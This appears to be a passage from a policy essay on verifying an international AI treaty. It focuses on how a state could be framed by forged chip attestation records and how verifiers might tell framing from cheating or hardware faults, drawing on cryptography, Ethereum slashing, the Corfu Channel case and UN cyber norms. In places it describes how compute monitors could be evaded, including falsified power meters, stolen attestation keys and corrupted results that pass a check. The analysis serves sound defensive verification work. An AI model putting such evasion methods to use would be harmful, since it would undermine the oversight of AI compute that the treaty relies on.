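The known cases therefore can't show how often such deceptions succeed. Suppose Olympic Destroyer and Turla were the only two ever exposed. The public record would look the same whether investigators expose nine out of ten and have probably missed none, or expose one in ten and have missed about 18.

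Forgers can also learn from failed forgeries. Kaspersky suspected that the attackers may have wanted researchers to find the false clues, so they could study the reactions and forge better next time. The company also told future forgers what to fix when it explained how it had exposed the header. A treaty verifier could keep some of its tests secret, but then an accused state couldn't check the results or use those tests in its defense.

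### Secret intelligence and valid signatures

The anonymous US officials blamed the GRU within about two weeks, but an accused state doesn't have to accept a conclusion it can't check. Cisco Talos observed that organizations with evidence from spies or intercepted messages may be the least willing to share it, because that could reveal how they got it. It also warned that a guilty country could deny an attack by citing researchers who had blamed someone else.

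Secrecy could hurt an honest state more directly. Under an AI treaty, the government with the best intelligence might be the accused state's main rival. That rival might know that a third country had planted the evidence and say nothing, to protect a source or because the accusation suited it. The accused state might not know that this intelligence existed, and so couldn't demand its release.

Researchers exposed the forged Rich header by comparing it with the rest of the program, which required only the file. The same method wouldn't expose a stolen attestation key, because a signature made with a stolen key is as valid as the chip's own. If the signed record is also internally consistent, investigators have to look for a mismatch between the record and outside evidence.

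## Protocols that keep an honest party from being framed

Cryptographers have worked on making false evidence impossible to produce, and have defined exactly what it means for an honest party to be safe from framing. Their protocols can protect that party even when almost everyone else is corrupt, but only if its secret key stays secret.

### The non-frameability game

A group signature lets a member of a group, such as an employee of a company, sign a message anonymously on the group's behalf. Anyone can check that a member signed it, but only an official called the opener can find out which one. A second official, the issuer, admits new members. A corrupt opener might frame an honest member by naming them as the signer of a message they didn't sign, and a corrupt issuer might help.

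*Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Shi and Zhang, 2004) formally defines security for groups whose members can join over time. One of its definitions, non-frameability, is written as a game. *On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues) restates the rules: the attacker starts with the secret keys of both the issuer and the opener, and can also rewrite the membership register, take over other members, and ask honest members to sign messages the attacker chooses.

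The attacker then has to produce a message, a signature on it, the name of a member, and a proof that this member signed. The attacker wins if the signature is valid, a public checking procedure accepts the proof, and the attacker never obtained that member's secret key or asked that member to sign that message.

A scheme is non-frameable if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has only a negligible chance of framing an honest party. "Negligible" means that as the designers increase a security setting k, which is roughly the length of the keys, the chance eventually falls below 1/k², 1/k¹⁰ and 1 over any other fixed power of k. A chance of 1 in 2ᵏ meets this standard. If each guess had that chance and k were 128, an attacker who made a trillion guesses a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of success. The definition doesn't guarantee a particular chance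 at a given key length, though, and the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

An honest member can be safe from framing even if the issuer and the opener are both corrupt, because each member creates their own key pair before joining and the issuer never learns the secret key. The opener also has to publish a proof that anyone can check. In an earlier model, a single authority held both roles and everyone had to trust it completely.

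Under a treaty, the chips would be the members, the manufacturer the issuer and the verifier the opener. A non-frameable scheme would stop a corrupt manufacturer and a corrupt verifier from working together to falsely attribute a record to an honest chip. That protection is lost if the manufacturer keeps copies of its chips' secrets, as Intel does with one of those secrets.

The definition also protects each member separately, but an accusation against one chip may be enough to start a case against a state. If every chip had a one-in-a-million chance of losing its key in a given year, a site with 100,000 chips would have about a 10 percent chance of losing at least one key that year.

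An attacker could also invent a member instead of framing a real one. *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig, 2025) gives a scheme that satisfies security definitions in the style of Bellare and colleagues, yet lets a corrupt opener produce valid signatures that belong to nobody who ever joined, even when the issuer is honest. The paper proposes additional requirements, one of which rules out accepted proofs against identities that the issuer never admitted. A treaty would need a similar requirement, because a verifier's employee who could invent a chip might not need to frame a real one.

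### The seller who could frame the buyer

A film company can hide a different watermark in every copy it sells. If a pirated copy turns up, the watermark identifies the original buyer. But the company also had that copy and could have leaked it, so a guilty buyer can claim that the company did.

Memon and Wong (2001), in *A buyer-seller watermarking protocol*, solved this by ensuring that the seller never learns exactly which marked copy the buyer receives. In two later versions, described by Goi, Phan and colleagues (2004) in *Cryptanalysis of Two Anonymous Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocols*, an independent authority creates the watermark and encrypts it so that only the buyer can read it. The seller encrypts the film in the same way, shuffles the encrypted watermark into a secret order, and combines the two without decrypting either. The seller can do this because the encryption is homomorphic,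 which means that certain calculations on encrypted data produce the correct result in encrypted form.

The buyer decrypts the result and gets a marked film that the seller has never seen. The buyer can't remove the watermark without knowing how the seller shuffled it. If that copy later appears on a pirate site, the seller couldn't have made it, so the buyer can't blame the seller. Hiding the marked copy from the seller therefore protects an honest buyer from framing and makes a guilty one easier to convict. A treaty would benefit from both, since a cheating state's best excuse is that someone could have framed it.

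The solution fails if the seller and the watermark authority conspire. In one of the two versions, the authority creates the watermark and can give it to the seller. In the other, the authority offers the buyer several encrypted watermarks and is not supposed to learn which one the buyer picks. Goi and colleagues found that part of the encrypted message stays the same, so the authority can identify the choice by comparing that part. Even with better encryption, the seller could show the authority the encrypted watermark it received, and the authority could look it up in its records. Goi and colleagues propose letting the buyer create the watermark.

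*An Effective and Secure Watermarking Protocol* describes another way to frame a buyer, in which the seller takes the watermark from one film and puts it into another film the same person bought. The watermark is genuine but incriminates the buyer over the wrong product. Chips could have the same problem if they signed only a total, such as the number of operations in a job. Someone could attach a genuine signature for an approved job to a description of a forbidden one. To prevent this, the chip would have to sign the total together with the job's hash, its start time and the verifier's random number.

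### Suspected or exposed

In *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel wanted networks to be able to settle "he-said-she-said" disputes, in which two computers accuse each other of failing. Their later system, *PeerReview* (2007), guarantees that a correctly working computer can always defend itself against a false accusation.

Each computer in PeerReview keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Every entry includes a hash of the previous one, and the computer regularly signs the latest hash and gives it to others. If the computer later changes the log, the new version won't match a signed hash that someone else holds. Other computers, called witnesses, fetch the log and run the same software on the recorded inputs. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the log proves misbehavior, and anyone can repeat the test.

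PeerReview treats silence differently from a failed test. A computer that doesn't answer is "suspected" until it does, and it becomes "exposed" only when there is proof against it. A correct computer may be suspected for a while, perhaps because of a broken connection, but no correct witness will ever expose it.

This is more lenient toward a framed state than Cankaya's draft, in which a state that can't produce the requested data fails the challenge outright. But a cheating state could refuse to answer and remain only suspected indefinitely, so a treaty would have to attach some consequence to prolonged suspicion. PeerReview also can't help an honest state whose log someone has destroyed, because a computer counts as correct only if it has kept its log.

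The test also assumes that honest software always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, which isn't quite true of AI chips. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, repeated a range of calculations on Nvidia graphics cards. Ordinary matrix multiplications, which make up most of AI training, gave bit-for-bit identical results. The results of some operations that add numbers in no fixed order differed between runs by a few parts in 100,000. A verifier would need to allow a measured tolerance for those operations, because demanding exact agreement would wrongly flag honest chips.

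### When somebody else has the key

All three protections depend on the honest party's key staying secret. In the non-frameability game, the attacker automatically loses if it takes the victim's key. In one of the watermarking protocols, buyers sent the watermark authority their private key, encrypted so that only a judge could read it. A seller who intercepted that message and conspired with the judge could obtain the buyer's marked copy. PeerReview can't tell whether a computer is misbehaving or a thief is using its key.

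The definitions therefore don't cover the thefts in the WireTap and TEE.fail experiments. Sakai and colleagues point out that in some group signature schemes, someone with a member's stolen key may even be able to "prove" that this member made old anonymous signatures that really came from other people. They propose a stricter requirement, opening soundness, under which nobody can prove that a signature came from anyone except the real signer.

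Another line of research helps when a forger breaks the mathematics rather than stealing the key. *Forgery-Resilience for Digital Signature Schemes* describes schemes in which a huge number of signatures for each message would pass the ordinary check, but only one is truly valid. A forger who solved the underlying mathematical problem would almost certainly produce one of the others, and a judge could detect the forgery. A thief with a copy of the key would presumably produce the valid one.

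The blockchain Ethereum has tried automatic punishment for contradictory signatures on a large scale. Its validators each deposit at least 32 ether, its currency, and then sign votes on which transactions to accept. If a validator signs two contradictory votes, anyone can submit the pair as proof. The software then takes part of the deposit and expels the validator, a penalty known as slashing. This happens regardless of who signed the votes or why, and the validator can't appeal. A thief with only the signing key couldn't withdraw the deposit, but could get the owner slashed.

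The well-known slashing cases have been mistakes. In February 2021, the staking company Staked had 75 validators slashed after a fault in its own systems. In April 2023, 11 validators run by the company RockLogic were slashed because the same keys were active on two systems at once. Operators like to keep a backup machine ready, and if it starts while the main one is still running, both will sign with the same keys.

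On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 more validators. They used SSV Network, which splits a validator's key among several operators so that none can sign alone. SSV said nobody had broken into its system and blamed the operators, one of which, Ankr, had been doing maintenance. Splitting a key offers no protection if a complete copy is in use somewhere else.

If a treaty verifier received two contradictory records signed with the same key, it would know that something was wrong but not whether the cause was a thief, a cheating owner or a technician who mishandled a backup of the key. It should open an inquiry instead of reaching a verdict. A treaty could rule out the backup mistake by requiring that the key never leave the chip, but then the chip's identity would be lost if the chip failed.

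Ethereum does make some allowance for accidents. Part of the penalty depends on how many other validators are slashed at around the same time, and is roughly

3 × S / T

where S is the total deposit of the slashed validators and T is the total deposit of all validators. For 39 validators out of about a million, this part comes to around 0.01 percent of each deposit. If a third of all validators were slashed together, they would lose everything. A treaty could likewise be lenient about one odd chip and severe about thousands. That would protect a state from isolated errors, but a framer who had found a flaw common to a whole chip model could trigger the severe response.

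### Keys that can't sign for the past

A chip that creates its own key, as the members of a group signature scheme do, still depends on its random number generator, which Becker and colleagues showed how to sabotage. To reduce that risk, the chip could combine its own random number with one from the inspected state and one from the verifier, each delivered in secret at installation. A rival that could predict the chip's number still couldn't work out the key without the state's number, and the state couldn't work it out without the verifier's. Some risk would remain, because an altered chip might not use the numbers it receives.

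The key could also change over time. For example, the chip could create 520 key pairs at installation, one for each week of the next ten years, and give the verifier a hash that commits the chip to all the public keys. At the end of each week, the chip would destroy that week's secret key. A thief who broke in during week 30 could sign records for that week and later weeks, but not for weeks 1 to 29. In more compact schemes, the chip calculates each new secret key from the last by a step that nobody knows how to reverse.

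Changing keys works only if the chip destroys its old secrets. AMD's Milan processors keep a permanent root secret, and anyone who extracts it can compute the keys for every version. A guilty state could still claim that its key was stolen, but changing keys would limit that claim. If the state said the theft happened in week 30, it would still have to answer for everything the chip had signed before then.

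The thief could still use the stolen keys to forge future signatures. To prevent this, the chip could create a completely new key every week and register it with the verifier in a request signed with the old key. A thief who wanted to keep forging would have to register a new key too. The verifier would then receive two different new keys, both signed with the same old key, and would know that someone had copied the old one. If the thief registered first and the real chip was locked out, an inspector could examine the chip.

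### Logs that several parties countersign

A signed record is harder to add to a case unnoticed if it has to appear in a public log first. Such a log arranges its entries in a hash tree. It combines its entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left at the top. Changing any entry changes the top hash.

Checking a single entry takes very little data. If 100,000 chips each added one record an hour, the log would gain 876 million entries in a year. Proving that the log contained a particular one of those records would take 30 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

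The hash tree doesn't stop whoever runs the log from keeping two versions and showing different ones to the accuser and the accused. The usual defense is to have independent witnesses countersign each new top hash after checking that entries have only been added to the log since the last one. If a treaty had five witnesses from different countries and required four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both versions for both to have enough signatures.

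The log would help an honest state in two main ways. A countersigned entry would prove that a report had arrived on time, so an employee of the verifier couldn't discard it and claim that the chip hadn't reported. The state could also watch the log for records signed with its own chips' keys. If a forged record appeared, the state could object and offer the real chip for inspection within the hour, instead of learning about the forgery months later. The records would have to contain only hashes or encrypted data, to keep the state's work schedule private.

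The witnesses would confirm when a record entered the log, but not whether it was true. In *Witnessd*, Condrey (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness in a system that collects evidence that a person really typed a document. The system sends hashes to outside timestamp services, which limits how far anyone can backdate the evidence, but someone who stole the system's secret could still forge new evidence.

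Condrey proposes that a challenger should have to make a specific claim, with a method, a time window and a way to test it, instead of just saying that the evidence might be fake. A framed state may be unable to meet that standard because the thief has good reason to hide the method and the date, though the standard seems fair for someone disputing a document.

### How many devices should have to agree

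The verifier could also refuse to convict on the word of any single device. Suppose that three devices monitor a site. A framer who tries to subvert one succeeds 5 percent of the time, and each device catches real cheating 80 percent of the time. If the devices are independent, the chance of a false verdict when all three must agree is

0.05³ = 0.000125

or 0.0125 percent. But they would catch only 0.8³, or 51 percent, of real cheating. If two out of three are enough, the chance of framing rises to 0.73 percent and detection rises to 90 percent.

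The table also includes a 1 percent chance that the framer finds a weakness that all the devices share and can subvert them together.

| Devices that must agree | Framing succeeds | Cheating detected | Framing succeeds, with a 1% shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14% | 99% | 15% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 90% | 1.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 51% | 1.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 94% | 1.1% |

The shared weakness makes framing about 80 times as likely under the rule that requires all three devices, and more than twice as likely under the two-of-three rule. Requiring three devices instead of two makes framing 58 times less likely without the shared weakness, but reduces the risk by less than half with it. In that case, the three-device rule also misses almost half of the cheats.

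Whether a 51 percent chance of detection is enough depends on what a cheater stands to gain. In the earlier deterrence example, the loss from being caught was 100 and the gain from cheating was 40, so a 51 percent chance would barely deter cheating. If the gain were 60, deterrence would fail at 51 percent but still hold at 90 percent.

Requiring all three devices to agree also means that a cheating state that learned how to blind one device would never be convicted. Under the two-of-three rule, the other two would still catch it 64 percent of the time. Two out of three looks like the better rule, and three out of five is better still if the parties can afford the extra devices.

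These figures hold only if the devices are independent. Condrey lists four conditions for independence: no one party controls both checks, no shared secret opens both, no common flaw affects both, and breaking one doesn't help to break the other. Three network taps from different companies could fail the third condition if they all contained the same TSMC-made processor, or the second if a single government office stored all their keys.

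A shared flaw may also be in the test instead of the hardware. Alpay and Başaran had four identical devices check a matrix multiplication using random test numbers that the attacker knew in advance. The attacker corrupted half of the result in a way that a check with those numbers couldn't detect. All four devices accepted it, and comparing their copies revealed nothing because the attacker had corrupted each one in the same way. A fifth identical device would have accepted it too. Alpay and Başaran then derived the test numbers from a hash of the claimed result, so that the attacker couldn't choose the corruption to suit the test. With this change, all four devices rejected the corrupted result.

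## Telling framing from cheating and from hardware faults

Protocols and countersigned logs make false evidence harder to produce, but the verifier still has to work out what caused each alarm. The equipment may have failed by accident, the state may have cheated, or someone else may have forged a record, induced a failure or started an unauthorized run on the state's chips.

Investigators have made progress in similar cases by comparing suspicious evidence with something it ought to match. They checked the uranium particles in Iran against Pakistani centrifuge parts, and the header in the Olympic Destroyer malware against the rest of the program. A treaty verifier can prepare for such comparisons by working out what evidence framing, cheating and hardware faults would each produce.

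### What each explanation predicts

The table gives these predictions for six tests. Compute accounting here means comparing the declared work with power readings. Retesting can mean sending a chip a new random number, repeating its stored work, or moving it to another building to see how it behaves. None of the six tests can reliably separate two columns marked with the same symbol († or ‡).

| Test | Fault † | Induced failure † | Cheating ‡ | Unauthorized run ‡ | Forged record |
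|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Adds up, with chips idle during gaps | Adds up, with chips idle during gaps | Unexplained use, unless the state falsified the readings | Unexplained use | Adds up |
| Signatures | Missing or invalid | Missing or invalid | Valid or missing | Valid or missing | Valid, but may conflict with the real chip's reports |
| Physical access | Nothing unusual | A visit to the chip, or nothing if a program caused the failure | Nothing unusual, since staff have access anyway | Nothing unusual if the culprit used the network or was on the staff | A visit to the chip, or nothing if the thief got the key elsewhere |
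| Pattern across chips | Follows age, batch or a shared part | Can imitate a fault | Many chips working together | Many chips working together | Often one chip or a few |
| Timing | Unrelated to politics | May suit a rival, or look random | Suits the state's plans | Can coincide with the state's plans | May suit a rival |
| Retesting | Finds a broken part, or nothing | Finds a broken part, or nothing | Confirms the run, if the stored data survive | Confirms the run, if the stored data survive | Finds no stored work that matches the record |

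A careful saboteur can make an induced failure look like an ordinary fault in every row. The program that locked up Intel processors in 2017, for example, left the machine undamaged. A careless saboteur may still show up in the badge records, or in the fault count after some months. Moving the chip to another building also helps narrow down the cause. If it keeps failing there, the chip itself is defective, though someone may have caused the defect. If it works, the cause was probably something at the original site, such as heat, software or a person.

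The verifier doesn't always need to tell framing from a hardware fault, because the state is innocent in both cases. It can clear the state without determining the cause. This lets any saboteur escape punishment, but it avoids punishing the state for something it didn't do.

Cheating is harder to distinguish from a run the state didn't authorize, because both can produce identical power readings, traffic and signatures. Investigators therefore need evidence about people, and Baker and colleagues describe a way to collect some of it. The relevant employees would regularly visit an office that the verifier secures, where they could check whether the state's declarations matched the work they had done. Each would stay for the same length of time, so that the employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

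Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, so a government that ordered a month-long forbidden run would have to keep many people quiet. But extending a legal run by three days might take only a handful of people, whether they worked for the government or for a framer. If the other employees noticed nothing, interviewing them wouldn't do much to distinguish cheating from framing.

A forged record differs from both because the computing never happened. The power readings should therefore clear the state, unless it could have falsified them. In that case, a forged record is also very hard to tell from real cheating.

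### A signed record against a clean power reading

Suppose the verifier receives a validly signed record of a specific forbidden run, but the site's power readings show no unexplained use. Either the record or the readings must be misleading. The verifier can estimate which by giving each explanation (framing, cheating or a hardware fault) a starting weight, then multiplying that weight by how likely each piece of evidence would be if the explanation were true.

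All the numbers here are invented. Out of 100 alarms, suppose that 90 come from faults, eight from cheating and two from forged records. Power readings would look clean after 90 percent of faults, 10 percent of cheating and 80 percent of forgeries. The figure for forgeries is slightly lower than for faults because a forger might pick a week when the readings were unclear. A fault would almost never produce a signed record of a forbidden run by accident, so its chance of doing so is 0.0001. Half of the cheats would leave such a record, and half of the forgers would succeed in planting one. The weights become

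fault: 90 × 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.0081

cheating: 8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4

forged record: 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives about 1 percent for a fault, 33 percent for cheating and 66 percent for a forged record. The example leaves out an induced failure, which wouldn't produce a signed record of a run, and an unauthorized run, which would normally show up in the power readings.

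Based on the signed record alone, the probability of cheating is 80 percent. The clean power reading lowers it to 33 percent because such a reading is eight times as likely after a forgery as after real cheating. If a cheating state could falsify the meter so that the reading looked clean half of the time instead of a tenth of the time, the weight for cheating would rise from 0.4 to 2, and its probability to 71 percent. The two explanations are equally likely if a cheating state has a one in five chance of producing a clean reading.

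The answer therefore depends on how far the verifier trusts the power meter. Baker and colleagues would estimate the chips' total operations by multiplying their power draw by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, then adding up the result over time. That efficiency depends on the kind of work, the temperature and the chip's clock speed, so one reading may fit several workloads. A cheat might also find a way to pack forbidden work into fewer chip-hours while keeping the power pattern of the declared work.

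A cheat could also bypass the meter with hidden cables or an unmetered generator. Inspectors can look for these, and compare the readings with the site's cooling equipment and the heat the site gives off. Tamper-evident packaging and cameras would protect the meters. These checks would justify a low estimate of the chance that a cheat could falsify a reading, such as the 10 percent in the example. The estimate would need to be higher for an old meter in a room that only the state's staff can enter.

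An honest state can fail this kind of accounting too. The verifier has to assume how efficiently the chips work, and it will prefer a high figure so that a cheating state can't hide computing by claiming its chips ran inefficiently. If it assumes 50 percent of the chips' theoretical speed and an honest laboratory reaches only 45 percent, a tenth of the assumed computing is unaccounted for. That exceeds the 8 percent at which our example site can no longer clear itself. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an efficiency that laboratories can achieve in practice and helping them reach it.

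The starting weights matter as much as the meter, and nobody has data on how often states would frame each other. If forged records caused only 0.2 alarms in 100 instead of two, the chance of cheating would be 82 percent even with the more trustworthy meter. A verifier would be more honest if it showed how the probability changes under several reasonable assumptions, because a single figure would hide this uncertainty.

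Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once the explanation is fixed, which may not be true. A state skilled enough to falsify a power meter could probably also have stopped its chips from signing an incriminating record. If such a record exists, the state was either careless or innocent, and a careless cheat is less likely to have falsified the meter. The 71 percent is therefore probably somewhat too high.

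### How sure the verifier has to be

Whether 71 percent is enough for a verdict depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. If W is the harm done by punishing an innocent state, M is the harm done by letting a cheat go, and p is the probability of cheating, a guilty verdict does less harm on average when

p > W / (W + M)

If punishing an innocent state is as harmful as letting a guilty one go unpunished, the verifier needs to be more than 50 percent confident that the state cheated. If punishing an innocent state is three times as harmful, the verifier needs to be more than 75 percent confident, and evidence that puts the probability of cheating between 50 and 75 percent no longer supports a verdict against the state.

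Measurements can't settle the values of W and M. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, where each side's proposed number of inspections was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept, not a figure from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, the kind that would have required on-site inspections.

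The parties to an AI treaty should choose the threshold before the first alarm, because afterwards the accuser will want a low one and the accused state will want a high one. They could also set a lower threshold for further inspection than for a penalty, since a mistaken inspection usually does less harm.

### "We were framed"

A state caught cheating can always claim, without evidence, that someone framed it. If the verifier has to disprove every such claim, it may never convict anyone.

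One possible answer is the standard that Condrey proposes for disputes about who typed a document, under which anyone who challenges the evidence must make a specific claim that others can test. The challenger would have to claim, for example, that someone with administrator rights set back the clock on a particular machine between 14:00 and 14:47. If the evidence comes from several independent sources, the challenger must make such a claim against each.

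A treaty might require a state that says it was framed to make a specific claim, such as that someone copied a particular chip's key while the chip was away for repair in March, and to point to a trace that inspectors could check. This would stop many empty excuses. A cheating state could still invent a theft, but its story would have to fit the repair records and the condition of the chip, and the state would risk being caught in a second lie.

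Iran's account of the uranium particles would have met most of this standard. It named a mechanism that inspectors could test, imported parts that were already contaminated, although Iran said for a long time that it didn't know where the parts came from. Its suspicion that attackers had used the cameras at Karaj would have met less of the standard, because Iran offered no trace of such an attack.

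But an honest victim may lack the evidence that the rule demands, because a thief who used an interposer may have left no mark on the chip. A framer who knew the rule would choose a method like that.

To illustrate the rule, suppose the starting weights are again eight for cheating and two for a forged record, and that 40 percent of framed states can make a specific claim that survives checking, while 5 percent of cheating states can fabricate one. Such a claim raises the chance that the state was framed from 20 to 67 percent, while the absence of one lowers it only to 14 percent. A good explanation should therefore count heavily in the state's favor. The lack of one should count only slightly against it, and dismissing every state without one would wrongly dismiss 60 percent of those that were framed.

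A fairer rule would be based on what the state did before the alarm. Condrey concedes that his kind of evidence can't be produced after the fact, and the same is true of sealed meters, countersigned logs and spare chips from each shipment. A treaty could require all of these. A state that had kept them and let inspectors use them could then argue that the record is false without knowing who forged it or how, which only the framer knows. A state that had failed to keep them would have a much weaker case.

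The verifier should look for signs of framing too, because it has access to evidence that the accused state lacks, such as its own staff records and reports from other sites with the same chips. It should also tell the state which chips and dates it suspects. An innocent state can't refute a claim that its records look suspicious, but it may be able to show that particular chips were switched off that week. The verifier should secure the logs and machines before sharing these details, since sharing them too early could help a cheat prepare an alibi.

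### Mines in the Corfu Channel

International judges have already had to decide whether a state was responsible for harm in its territory when nobody could prove who caused it. In the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Britain blamed Albania for mines that damaged two British destroyers in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946. By Britain's count, 44 people died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later, the British navy swept the channel and found 22 moored mines.

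Albania suggested that someone had laid the minefield after the explosions. The Court reasoned that only moored mines similar to those in the minefield could have caused the damage to the ships. If Albania was right, at least two other such mines must have been lying near each other in a channel that the British navy had swept in 1944 and checked twice in 1945. The Court found this too improbable to accept. A verifier could assess a claim of planted evidence in the same way, by asking what else would have to be true.

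Britain also argued that Albania had laid the mines itself, or had connived with Yugoslavia to have them laid. It offered no evidence for the first claim. For the second, it relied on a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships shortly before the explosions. The Court said that so grave a charge needed "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". One of Albania's lawyers suggested that Greece might have laid the mines. The Court dismissed this as "mere conjecture" and concluded that those responsible remained unknown.

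The Court could still decide whether Albania had known about the mines. It held that a state's control over its territory neither proves that it knew about an unlawful act there nor shifts the burden of proof. But the state may have to explain what happened, and can't simply answer that it doesn't know. The other side often can't collect direct evidence inside the country, so it may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as that evidence leaves "no room for reasonable doubt".

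Part of that evidence was Albania's behavior. Its coastal forces watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. After the minesweeping, Albania protested strongly about the British ships but not about the minefield, though laying it without Albania's permission would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Albania also opened no inquiry into the explosions, whereas Greece immediately appointed a commission to investigate them.

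For the rest of its evidence, the Court sent naval experts to the coast, where they sailed a small, blacked-out motor ship past a lookout point on a moonless night in January 1949. Observers on shore heard it from 1,800 meters away and saw it at 570 meters. The minelayers would have spent at least two hours within about 500 meters of the shore, so the experts concluded that a normal lookout must have noticed the minelaying. According to a summary by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the Court held Albania responsible for the explosions and the loss of life.

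A verifier could try a similar experiment after an alleged unauthorized run. Neutral experts would secretly start a harmless job of about the same size at the site and see whether the staff noticed it during their normal work. If the staff missed it, the state's claim of ignorance would be more believable. The hijacked Ray clusters suggest that some operators would miss it. But staff who expected a test might be unusually alert or pretend not to notice, so the experts would need to choose the time and compare the result with logs from before the alarm.

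The Court's reasoning gives states a reason not to monitor their data centers closely, because a state that does would find it harder to claim ignorance than a careless one. A treaty could avoid this by setting a minimum standard of monitoring.

Albania's silence also counted heavily against it, even though the burden of proof never formally shifted. An honest state accused of violating an AI treaty should therefore protest against the intrusion itself and open an inquiry straight away. A cheating state can do the same for show, so a protest proves little by itself. An inquiry is more convincing if outsiders can see its evidence.

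### Substantiating an accusation of cyberattack

Governments have discussed the same problem for cyberattacks, which may come from machines in one country while the attackers are in another. A United Nations (2015) expert group recommended that states not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) explains what this means for a state under suspicion. Experts from 25 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on its text.

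The experts said that tracing an attack to a state's territory or computer systems may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations "should be substantiated". An accuser should consider the technical details, the scale and effects of the incident, its wider context, and the results of consultations between the states. The experts also don't expect a state to monitor all activity on its networks.

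The United Nations report describes a first exchange that could also work for an AI treaty. The affected state notifies the state where the activity seems to come from, which acknowledges the notice and makes every reasonable effort to help establish what happened. The notified state can acknowledge the notice without agreeing with it, and isn't responsible just because it received one. This would let a framed state answer quickly without appearing to confess.

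The recommendations on how states should behave are voluntary, and the report doesn't define how much evidence makes an accusation "substantiated". An accuser can therefore call its evidence sufficient and keep it secret, as the anonymous American officials did after the attack on the Olympics. An AI treaty would need to name a body that sees the evidence and decides whether it is sufficient.

UNIDIR's *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, divides attribution into factual, legal and political parts, which is useful when judging an unauthorized run. Investigators may establish that the run happened and who started it. Lawyers may still find the state in breach if the treaty forbids any run on its territory, regardless of who ordered it. Other governments then have to decide how to respond, and they can ask the state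 to fix its security without punishing it as a cheat. The three answers can differ only if the treaty allows more than one verdict.

China and the United States could agree to stricter duties than these, such as making each state responsible for any run it could have prevented with reasonable security. That would stop a government from leaving its data centers unsecured and then blaming an intruder, but it would also make a poorly defended state easier to frame.

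### Making framing a bad bet

Clearing an innocent state doesn't stop a framer from trying again. Framing stops being worthwhile when

q × L > s × G + D

Here q is the chance that investigators identify the framer, and L is what the framer then loses. s is the chance that the false alarm leads to action against the state, and G is what the framer gains from that action. D is what the framer gains by creating doubt, even if nobody acts on the alarm.

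Suppose, as an invented example, that L is 100, G is 40 and D is 5. If half of the false alarms lead to action, the framer expects to gain 25, so investigators must identify the framer more than 25 percent of the time to deter it. If better verification cuts the share of false alarms that lead to action to one in 20, the expected gain falls to 7, and any chance of identification above 7 percent is enough. Rules that require several independent devices to agree therefore help with deterrence. They also work against framers whom nobody can identify or punish, which matters because public charges can take years, as they did after Olympic Destroyer.

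Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states may lose confidence in chip monitoring because they think subversion is likely, even if no one has subverted it. He suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. A government that wanted to wreck the treaty might welcome that outcome. It could succeed without getting anyone convicted if its forgery persuaded both sides that no signed record was reliable. It would gain less from this if states had a second kind of evidence ready, such as power readings, because the treaty could then survive the loss of one instrument.

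A treaty could also make causing a false alarm expensive without identifying who did it. For example, the two main parties could pay equally into a fund that compensates any state cleared after a pause. The month-long pause in our earlier example would cost about $146 million, so a rival that had secretly caused the alarm would pay $73 million. That is probably too little to deter a government that expects to gain a month's lead in AI, and the fund wouldn't deter a third state that doesn't pay into it. The innocent state would also pay half of its own compensation.

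A matching pause would address the lead more directly. If the other main party had to switch off the same amount of computing during the investigation, it would gain no time on the accused state. But honest officials might hesitate to raise an alarm, and a cheating state could use its own violation to slow its rival. A third state would gain the most, since one forged record could stop both main parties at once. A matching pause therefore makes sense only if the main parties fear each other more than they fear outsiders.

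Investigators could raise the chance of identification by looking for people who took part in the framing. Baker and colleagues suggest inviting leading hardware security researchers to report cheating, because there are so few of them. One academic they interviewed put the number in the United States at 100 to 200, counting graduate students, and another estimated at least 200 in Europe. A government that wanted to steal keys from guarded chips or plant a hardware Trojan would need people with similar skills, so the same invitation could cover framing.

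Rewards and asylum might persuade some of them to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines they help bring about. A treaty has no such fine to share unless it sets a penalty for framing. A government that used its own intelligence officers would be much harder to expose this way than one that hired outside experts.

Insiders acting alone have to be deterred by national criminal law and by records that make investigators likely to find the culprit. A state that wants others to believe it was the victim also has a reason to prosecute such a person openly. But it might be tempted to convict a convenient employee, so the verifier should see the evidence before accepting the verdict.

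Some existing commitments cover parts of a framing operation. In the 2021 United Nations report, the experts reaffirmed that states must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. They also recommended measures to keep harmful hidden functions out of technology products. A treaty could also make framing a separate violation, with penalties such as losing the right to request inspections for some years.

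The accusation of framing would then need as much care as the original accusation. An accused state will often suspect its main rival, but naming that rival without proof would repeat what Albania's lawyer did with Greece. The state can argue that the record is false without saying who forged it. If a treaty punished framing on weaker evidence than it required for cheating, a third country could forge a record against one party, leave clues pointing to the other, and get both punished.
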